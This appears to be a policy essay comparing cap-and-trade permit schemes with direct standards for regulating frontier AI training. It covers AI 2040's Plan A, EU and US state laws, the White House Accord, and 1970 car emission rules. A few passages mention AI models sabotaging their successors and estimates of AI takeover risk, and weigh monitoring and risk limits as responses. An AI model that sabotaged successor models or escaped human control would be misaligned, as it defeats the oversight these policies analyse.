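Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and that permits would be one layer among evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold, and to keep the monitoring from turning into government surveillance of private research. He still favours the scheme because imperfect pricing "outperforms no pricing at all".

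His evidence is that emissions covered by the EU carbon market have fallen by about 47 percent. That figure includes the effects of recessions and of subsidies for renewable power. Colmer and colleagues estimate that the scheme itself cut French manufacturers' emissions by 14 to 16 percent in its first two phases. Permits for AI should also be compared with direct standards, which some governments already impose, rather than with no pricing.

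Christoph would spend the revenue from permit auctions on audits, evaluation and safety research in countries that lack them. Permits for five runs of 10^27 FLOP would raise about $1.7 billion at the price above. That would pay for a lot of auditors, but most of the money would come from American companies, and Congress would have to agree to send it abroad.

### Permits for using models

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, instead aims to reduce AI companies' energy use and let smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, which would need at least 120,000 H100 chips. Under their scheme, the government would give every company above a certain size free allowances for the power used in serving customers. Companies could sell allowances they didn't need or save them for later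 years.

The scheme exempts training, so it would not limit frontier runs. It might even encourage them slightly, because it would make using chips to serve customers more expensive relative to using them for research.

The central result comes from a model of one company. Let *x* be the compute it uses and *a* the cost of each unit. The model's error is *x*^(−*k*), which falls as compute rises, and *k* determines how fast. Without any scheme, the company chooses the *x* that minimises its error plus its costs:

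*x*^(−*k*) + *ax*.

The slope of this sum is zero at *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). Now suppose the company receives free allowances for *F* units and can buy or sell allowances at a price *b*. It minimises

*x*^(−*k*) + *ax* − *b*(*F* − *x*),

where the last term is what it earns from selling spare allowances or pays for extra ones. Each unit of compute now costs *a* + *b*, even if the allowance for it was free. The best choice becomes *x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always lower. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, compute falls from 10 units to about 7.1, or by 29 percent.

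The algebra is right, but it assumes the permit price *b*, which in a real market would depend on how many allowances the government issued. Suppose identical companies each get allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each would want to sell 2.9 units, so the price would fall to zero and they would all go back to using 10 units. The table shows what the price would have to be for identical companies with these values of *k* and *a*.

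| Allowances per company | Permit price | Compute used | Error plus computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 8 | 0.205 |
| 7.1 | 0.010 | 7.1 | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 5 | 0.250 |

So the fall in compute comes entirely from the government issuing fewer allowances than companies want. Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company can be better off under the scheme. In the example, a company is better off at a price of 0.01 if it receives allowances for more than about 8.3 units. But it gains by selling allowances to companies that received too few, and they are worse off. Identical companies can't all gain, as the last column shows.

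In Bornstein and Bedi's model, each company takes the permit price as given, but they call the market for the best AI models an oligopoly. In Hahn's model, a large seller would hold back allowances to raise the price. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that the government could give fewer allowances to a company that behaves monopolistically, but the regulator would first have to tell such behaviour from ordinary caution about future needs.

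The error term also may not suit companies that serve customers, because it is based on how AI models improve when developers train them with more compute. These companies mostly use more compute because they have more customers or because customers ask for longer answers, and both bring in revenue that the economic model leaves out. If a company's sales grow with its compute, it might cut back by much less than 29 percent.

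The most serious problem is the way the government hands out allowances. Each company would receive

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*,

where *O* is the number of operations it performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark gets enough allowances for everything it does. One that uses 20 percent less power per operation gets enough for 1.25 times its operations. If customers want twice as many answers, *O* doubles and so do the allowances. The scheme limits the power used per operation and leaves the number of operations free to grow, much as the American lead programme limited lead per gallon.

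Bornstein and Bedi describe how the EU averages *O* over two years, which would delay the increase. If officials counted only past operations and set the benchmark strictly, total use could grow only as fast as companies beat the benchmark. But Bornstein and Bedi present the lack of a cap on output as an advantage of benchmarking, because it keeps companies from moving abroad. Their allocation rule therefore has the same weakness as the credit programmes they criticise.

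The rule also undermines the formula, because allowances based on recent output reward companies for using more, as Hahn and Stavins explained for pollution. If a company recovers half the permit price of each unit through next year's allowances, its effective cost per unit is *a* + *b*/2, and with the same numbers it uses 8.2 units instead of 7.1. If it recovers the full permit price, its use returns to 10 units.

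Smaller companies may gain less than the paper suggests. Academics and companies below the size threshold get no allowances, so they have none to sell. Among the companies above it, the most efficient ones gain, and these may well be the largest, which can afford the newest chips. Bornstein and Bedi's main example of a smaller company that became efficient under pressure is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but that pressure came from American export controls on chips, which restrict quantity and allow no trading. DeepSeek is evidence that a tight limit makes developers more efficient, which would support a direct standard as much as a permit scheme.

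### Plan A's permits for chips and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Larsen and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious scheme, which would cap hardware and robots. It presents its recommended policy, called Plan A, as a story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, from about 2030 to 2040. Most other countries join them.

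In the scenario, the participating countries confine heavily automated industry to special economic zones and limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports that the United States gets 35 percent of the total, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The compute cap is roughly 800 times what the five leading developers had between them at the end of 2025, which was about 6 million H100-equivalents.

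Accounts of the growth limit differ. A summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a limit of one doubling a year. The scenario's compute figures fit this better than fourfold growth. If 5 billion H100-equivalents are 35 percent of the world's total in 2032, the total is about 14 billion. Hamamoto gives 60 billion for 2034, which is about two doublings in two years. Over five years, annual doubling multiplies compute by 32, while fourfold annual growth multiplies it by about 1,000.

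In the scenario, governments auction the permits, according to the blog summary *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*. Demand in 2032 is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The money funds a dividend for every American adult, which Hamamoto puts at $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035. The 2032 figures are roughly consistent, since permits for 80 million robots would bring in $16 trillion and dividends for about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion.

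They also depend on the economy growing by about 50 percent in 2032. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if the technological one is right. Hamamoto reports Pethokoukis's objection that even 50 percent growth over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. If he is right, companies might want fewer robots than the cap allows. The permits would then be almost worthless, as they were in the EU's first phase, and there would be little money for the dividend. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* accepts that the projections are too optimistic but argues that the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. That seems right for the slowdown in AI research, which doesn't depend on permit revenue. It is much less clear that public support would survive, because the dividend compensates people who lose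 their jobs.

This is the best-designed market of the four schemes. Factories, warehouses, hospitals and data centres would all bid, so no single buyer could easily control the price. These buyers would value a robot very differently, and trading saves most when valuations differ. Inspectors can count robots and chips much more easily than they can assess the danger of a training run, although officials would have to decide which machines qualify as robots.

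Dividing the total between countries would be harder. China has about four times as many people as the United States, yet accepts a smaller share in the scenario. China would probably ask for shares based on population or on the number of robots each country already has, and the United States would object to both.

Direct rules, rather than the permits, also determine which models anyone may train, and developers can't buy exemptions from them. Under the proposal, governments halt all new training runs in 2029 while companies go on serving existing models. Owners of large numbers of chips must declare them. Research resumes in 2030, but developers have to publish almost all of it and satisfy regulators that it is safe. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts, governments stop any further increase in capability. The AI Futures Project's August proposals for rules that the United States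 could introduce on its own also consist entirely of direct standards, such as a minimum share of compute for serving customers.

The compute permits have a supporting role in safety. If countries let chips pile up during a slowdown and the agreement then collapsed, developers would race with far more compute than before. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they could have ten or even a hundred times as much. A cap on growth slows this build-up but doesn't prevent it, since even one doubling a year brings a tenfold increase in less than four years. The scenario therefore adds a physical safeguard, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival power could destroy them if the deal failed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this, though the survey predicts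 that good economic terms would persuade them.

Permits might eventually have to cover ordinary electronics too, because someone who collected enough consumer devices could in principle use them for training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A would call for redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, bringing them under cap-and-trade, or capping only those that manufacturers hadn't redesigned. The last option would give manufacturers a reason to redesign their chips, because redesigned chips would need no permit.

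Other critics doubt that governments could run any of this. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that an American president can't simply order the changes. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear claims about property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. This objection applies particularly to the permit system, because Congress would have to pass laws to create the auctions, the dividend and the caps.

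*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario's direct rules, under which countries ban a training practice when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. It argues that this is only a way for powerful countries to use force with better information. A reply from the plan's side says that the team debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better structure, and that even transparency with case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present. A permit cap at least sets a number that both sides can check, though the same bargaining would determine that number.

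The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its plan to be adopted. Hamamoto reports that the project's members put the chance at 3 to 15 percent, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for the plan or something like it.

### Auctioning a few training slots

A government could also auction a small number of training slots, perhaps three frontier runs a year. This is the easiest of the four schemes to enforce, because regulators would know who had won, could place inspectors at three sites, and could treat any other run of that size as illegal.

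A limit on the number of runs does not limit their size. A developer that had paid billions for a slot would want to train the largest model it could, so the government would also need a ceiling on each run, as in Calero's mix. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, three slots would allow at most 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and the auction would only determine which companies got the slots.

The objection to auctions is that the highest bidder is the company that expects the most profit, which may not be the safest. Suppose developers A and B would each earn $10 billion from a successful run and lose $50 billion if it ended in disaster. A thinks the chance of disaster is 1 percent, and B thinks it is 10 percent. A slot is then worth $9.4 billion to A, which is 99 percent of $10 billion minus 1 percent of $50 billion, and $4 billion to B, so A wins the auction. This is a good result if A's run really is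 safer, but if both runs are equally dangerous, A wins only because it is less worried about disaster.

Neither bid includes the harm to anyone else. The government could charge the winner for that harm, multiplying outsiders' possible loss by the assessed chance of disaster. If outsiders stood to lose $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance would mean a charge of $10 billion, and even A would not want the slot. At 0.1 percent, the charge would be $1 billion, and A could still bid up to $8.4 billion. The assessors' estimate, not the bidding, would decide whether the run went ahead, so this version has the same weakness as Christoph's multiplier.

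Another variant would require a developer to buy a majority of a panel's votes before each run, for example six of eleven. A panel member who thought the run dangerous could refuse to sell or ask for a very high price. This would stop some runs that most of the panel feared, but it wouldn't reward members for judging risk well, because a member who sold a vote too cheaply would keep the money unless the disaster happened. Betting markets also fail to reward good judgement about the worst outcomes, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Liability and insurance can reward good judgement only about smaller losses, such as lawsuits, that people will live to settle.

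Slots would also shut companies out more completely than permits for compute. If five developers compete for three slots, at least two can't train a frontier model that year, and a leading company would gain from buying a second slot and leaving it unused. Limiting each company to one slot would prevent that. The government could also admit only bidders that met a safety standard, and that standard would then protect the public more than the auction would.

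Of the four schemes, only Plan A would have a market with many varied buyers, like the environmental markets that saved money. Plan A leaves decisions about frontier training to direct rules.

| | Risk-weighted permits | Permits for using models | Plan A | Training slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government limits | Compute in high-stakes training runs | Power used to serve customers | Each country's chips and robots | Number of frontier runs a year |
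| How companies get permits | Auction | Free, according to use and efficiency | Auction | Auction |
| Who would trade | About five developers | Companies above a size threshold | Businesses across the economy | About five developers, if the government allowed resale |
| Whether the total is fixed | Only after risk weighting | Not clearly, since allowances follow use | Yes, but it at least doubles each year | Yes for the number of runs, but not for their size without a ceiling |
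| What makes training safer | The multiplier, alongside other rules | Nothing, as training is exempt | Direct rules on research and training | Nothing, unless bidders must first meet a standard |
| Main weakness | Nobody can check the weights against past disasters | Assumed permit price and no firm cap | Needs a US–China deal and very fast growth | The most optimistic bidder may win |

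## How well do direct standards suit a handful of developers?

Even Plan A leaves frontier training to direct standards, which come in four kinds. A government can require safeguards around a run, require approval before it starts, limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research, or cap the size of each run. As of December 2026, only safeguards were legally required anywhere, and the rest were proposals.

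### Required safeguards

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Unless the developer successfully contests this, it must test the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these harms. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

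The office sent its first formal questions on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish a summary of their test results, a framework for evaluating catastrophic risks, and a report on each frontier model, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers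 largely choose their own safeguards, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each breach of their own frameworks. At its reported sales rate in July 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also concerns safeguards, but it has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing. Each signatory promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check that the monitoring works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord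 names no common auditor or testing method.

On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

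### Approval before a run

No government requires a developer to get approval before it trains a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to proposing this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, submit it to mandatory outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training as well as release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

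The fourth principle is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to improve its successors. The fifth would slow the whole industry, and Amodei prefers to do this with capability thresholds rather than compute caps. An agency would block models above a threshold unless their developers had improved safety to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for the thresholds.

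Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving the next one. In August the AI Futures Project suggested waiting nine months. If a company finished a stronger model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its research tools about one generation behind its best model, and a nine-month wait about three. According to Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers Amodei's waiting periods too short because AI progress could still accelerate dramatically.

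Congress has passed nothing of this kind. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Trump could veto it.

### A limit on the share of compute

Dean and Larsen propose that no company spend more than 15 percent of its compute on making models more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself. They think a one-year delay is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

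At the example company in their plan, capability work takes 66 percent of compute, so the 15 percent cap would cut it by more than three quarters. But because the cap is a share of total compute, capability work could return to its original level once the company's total had grown 4.4-fold. If the company doubled its compute every year, that would take a little over two years, so a government that wanted a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the percentage.

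In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project set minimum shares of computing instead, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that hid capability research in that share would pay for the computing and give its rivals the results. But companies might keep their newest methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the results looked useful.

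### A ceiling on run size

The thresholds in the EU, California and New York trigger duties but don't stop anyone from training a larger model. No law sets a ceiling, although Calero's mix of policies includes one. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

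The most detailed plan for stopping new frontier runs relies on controlling chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. Some of these new chips would have an approved model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, built into their circuits. Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody was training on them, and retire them as the new ones arrived.

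The plan puts the burden of enforcement on chip suppliers, which are even fewer than the developers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. Fithian also thinks a frontier run would be hard to hide, since GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. However, the plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause. Three of the researchers, writing in Mint, also concede that developers of already approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. Freezing the frontier would protect those developers from competitors with better models.

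| Rule | Kind | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safeguards | Testing, risk reduction and security above 10^25 FLOP | Binding, with fines since August |
| California SB 53 | Safeguards | Published framework and reports above 10^26 FLOP | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Safeguards | Similar duties above 10^26 FLOP | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 |
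| White House Accord | Safeguards | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Voluntary |
| Amodei's outline | Approval, with safeguards | Power to block training, and a wait of 60–90 days | Proposal |
| 15 percent cap | Share of compute | No more than 15 percent for capability research | Proposal |
| Hardwired pause | Ceiling on runs | No new chips that can train frontier models | Proposal |

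### Five companies a regulator can study

With tradable permits, the regulator doesn't need to learn every firm's costs. That advantage mattered for RECLAIM's hundreds of facilities but matters much less with five developers, because a regulator can read each company's plans, question its engineers, and set separate terms for each one.

The regulator doesn't need very accurate estimates to do this. Suppose it sets separate limits for firms A and B, which again have to cut 8 tonnes between them, and B's cuts actually cost three times as much as A's. If the regulator believes they cost twice as much, it orders A to cut 5.3 tonnes and B to cut 2.7, at a total cost of about $50. If it believes they cost five times as much, the cuts are 6.7 and 1.3 tonnes, and the total is again about $50. The lowest possible cost is $48, and equal cuts cost $64. A permit market in which the firms started with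 equal shares and A could set the price would cost $51. So limits based on rough estimates can capture most of the saving from trade, and with few firms they can do as well as a real market.

The regulator also needs people inside the companies for other reasons. Amodei's resident evaluators, whom he compares with bank supervisors, would be there to check safety, but they would also see planned runs, idle chips and unmet customer demand. The regulator can then set terms that reflect each company's weaknesses. It could make one developer repair its defences against theft before its next run while letting another go ahead, whereas an ordinary permit gives every buyer the same right.

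It is unclear how much the evaluators will see. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised them employee-level access, but the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far given less, partly to protect their intellectual property. An official with legal powers could demand more access than evaluators whom the labs have invited.

### What the companies know

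Companies that negotiate their own limits have an incentive to exaggerate their costs. If B persuaded the regulator that its cuts cost ten times as much as A's, it would have to cut only 0.7 tonnes. The total cost would be about $54, still well below the $64 for equal cuts, but A would pay about $17 more than under the cheapest division and B about $10 less. A would presumably dispute B's figures, and five companies that know one another's business are better placed than any official to catch exaggeration. If all of them exaggerated by the same factor, the division would stay the same.

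The developers could do more damage by all telling the regulator that the overall limit was ruinous. Companies can lobby against a permit cap in the same way, but the permit price later provides some evidence of their costs, which a direct standard does not. With only a handful of negotiated sales a year, though, the price might reflect rivalry between developers more than cost.

Outsiders have a harder time learning about danger. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026) opposed technical standards for frontier developers at that stage because its author doubted that policymakers could design them.

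Approval rules partly answer this by moving the burden of proof. The agency judges the company's evidence instead of inventing the right safeguards itself, and the company bears the delay if the evidence isn't good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose later. They warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong against approval of individual models and would apply equally to risk-weighted permits. It has less force against a 15 percent cap, which an inspector can enforce without judging whether any model is dangerous, if the company's compute accounts are sound.

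### Rules that age

With training compute growing about fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run when a law passes will be only a tenth of the largest run less than a year and a half later. The existing thresholds show this effect. If GPT-6 Astra's training took as long as Fithian thinks, the rough estimate of its compute rises to between 2 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 200 to 300 times the EU's threshold and 20 to 30 times the one in California and New York.

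A compute threshold that triggers duties will cover too many companies if it isn't raised as training runs grow. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from the American right, quotes the complaint that a 10^25 threshold in draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would treat models trained with 1 percent of the frontier's compute as frontier models. SB 53 limits this problem by applying its heavier duties only to companies that meet a revenue test. A fixed ceiling on run size, by contrast, protects less each year as better methods produce more capable models from the same compute.

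Legislators can plan for this. The EU's law lets the Commission change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. A rule also need not depend on a fixed number of operations. "No model less than nine months old may do AI research" keeps its meaning however large the runs become, as does a duty on the five companies with the most compute.

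Standards are also easier to revise than permit caps. A government could reduce the uncertainty this creates for companies by publishing a schedule of limits in advance and stating the grounds on which it would depart from that schedule.

### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is greatest when a few rich companies care intensely about each decision, supply most of the agency's information and employ most of the experts it might hire. All of this is true of frontier AI, and resident inspectors would bring the agency and the companies even closer.

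The signatories of the Accord plan to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could later become law, so six companies may end up writing the rules for themselves and for everyone who didn't sign. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In his essay, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite, including a federal law that leaves states free to go further and doesn't weaken companies' liability for harm. Bullock agrees with many of the essay's proposals but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation.

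Hot Air alleges that the outside auditors would come from a circle of organisations tied to Anthropic and its backers. The article's evidence is personal and financial connections, and it doesn't show that any auditor has treated the company leniently. Still, few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one or hope to.

Developers would also lobby over the terms of a permit market, including free permits, chip conversion rates and any risk multiplier. But a legislature can settle the main terms of a market once, while bargaining over a standard happens repeatedly. That favours permits in industries where the terms can stay fixed for years, but AI isn't one of them.

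Governments can reduce the danger of a company winning over its regulator by choosing the auditors themselves instead of letting companies hire them, publishing each company's limit with the reasons for it, and barring inspectors from joining a company they have recently inspected. Competition between developers also helps, since four rivals will notice if the fifth gets lenient terms, but not where all five want the same thing, such as a loose overall limit or a rule that burdens newcomers. The EU and the American states provide a further check, because a company would have to win over several regulators.

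### Different costs, and no reward for doing better

A uniform limit doesn't account for differences in cost between companies. Under a 15 percent cap on capability research, a company that now spends half its compute on that research would have to cut it by 35 percent of its total compute, while one that spends two thirds would have to cut it by over 50 percent. But the savings from trading may be modest. In the earlier example of five developers, perfect trading reduced costs by about 18 percent, and setting a separate limit for each company could achieve much of that reduction.

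The lack of reward is a more serious problem, because a developer that has met the EU's requirements or its own published framework gains nothing under the law by making its models even safer.

Calero's answer is to let a company earn a higher limit with a safety case. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on each company's assessed risk works similarly. It would allow each of three companies an average chance of roughly 1 percent a month of causing a permanent loss of human control. The group admits that this figure is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group proposes the figure because it puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if companies race at full speed, and thinks such a limit could lower it to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

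A risk limit would reward behaviour that a cap on compute can't. A company could move faster if it chose a design whose reasoning people can read, paid for better monitoring, or withdrew a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. It would gain from using methods ten times less efficient if they were safer. A risk limit would also slow the late stages of development, when the group thinks extra time is most useful, while a constant cap on research compute mostly slows the early stages, when models are relatively weak.

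The reward could be large, because approval a month earlier could be worth about $1 billion to Anthropic, as in the earlier example of fines.

The same billion dollars gives a company a reason to press the assessors for a lower estimate. The group also worries that monthly estimates would give companies little reason to do safety research whose benefits come years later, and warns that a poorly run version could displace rules that are harder to game. A government could limit the damage by setting the ordinary cap low enough to be acceptable without any safety case. It could then raise the cap only in steps, and only for evidence that inspectors can reproduce, so that a company that fooled its assessors would gain only one step.

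### The American car standards of 1970

The United States once set a very strict standard for an industry about as concentrated as frontier AI. In 1970, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold roughly four of every five new cars. A year earlier, the carmakers had settled a federal lawsuit over an alleged conspiracy to hold back pollution controls, so Congress had little reason to trust them about what was feasible. It wrote the targets into the Clean Air Act. New cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No carmaker had the technology to meet these targets. The fine was up to $10,000 a car, nearly three times the price of a typical one, and companies couldn't trade the obligation.

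The carmakers asked for the one-year extension that the law allowed. The EPA refused in 1972, a federal court sent the decision back, and in 1973 the agency granted the extension but set interim limits, which were stricter in California. Congress postponed the targets again in 1974, during the energy crisis. The EPA postponed them again in 1975, and Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Model year in the 1970 law | Model year the limit took effect |
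|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Although the targets slipped by five to 18 years, the law changed the cars quickly. Hardly any earlier car had a catalytic converter, but most 1975 models did, because the interim limits were hard to meet without one. By 1981 carmakers were fitting a more advanced type that also removed nitrogen oxides. The EPA also didn't have to rely on the big three for information. Honda, then a small newcomer to the American market, showed that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, which weakened the claim that no carmaker could meet them.

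The standard was late partly because the penalty was too drastic to use. A carmaker without a certificate for its new models had nothing to sell that year, and the companies knew that no administration would close General Motors. A government could more credibly withhold approval for a training run, since the developer could still sell its existing models and rent out its idle chips. A developer also could not claim that a ceiling on run size or a cap on research compute was technically impossible to meet. It could make that claim about safeguards that nobody has invented yet, so a legislature that demanded them by a fixed date should expect requests for delay.

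The delays also caused several more years of smog, a harm the country could tolerate. But if one unsafe model could cause an irreversible disaster, a rule that takes effect five years late may be useless. Regulators would do better to follow the example of the 1975 interim limits, which were weaker than the law's targets but took effect almost on time.

### If Chinese developers keep going

Opponents of any American limit argue that Chinese developers would catch up. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put them six to seven months behind, based on public release dates. It would add about two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer. It estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American models to copy or American methods to follow. The estimate starts from the leading American companies' roughly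 16-fold advantage in compute, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Learning from the answers of American models closes about half of that gap.

Sixteenfold is four doublings, so on this scale each halving of compute sets the Americans back a little over three months. The 15 percent cap would cut capability research at the example company by a factor of 4.4, which amounts to a delay of about seven months. The remaining lead would be about six months, or about three if Chinese developers still recovered half of it by copying. This calculation is crude and leaves out AI that speeds up its own development, but it agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Delaying the release of finished models seems likely to use up less of the lead, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for the models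 they learn from.

Some evidence suggests the lead is already smaller. Hot Air cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from November 2026, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence, but a three-month lead leaves little room for error. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter chip export controls, a ban on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better defences against theft and copying. The think tank IFP recommends that the government also use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify limits on both sides.

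The objection applies to tradable permits as well, because a cap that removes the same amount of compute reduces the lead by the same amount on average. Trading might preserve more of the lead at the very top, since the strongest company could buy permits from the others and train a larger model than a uniform limit would allow. But that would concentrate compute in one run, which a ceiling on run size is meant to prevent.
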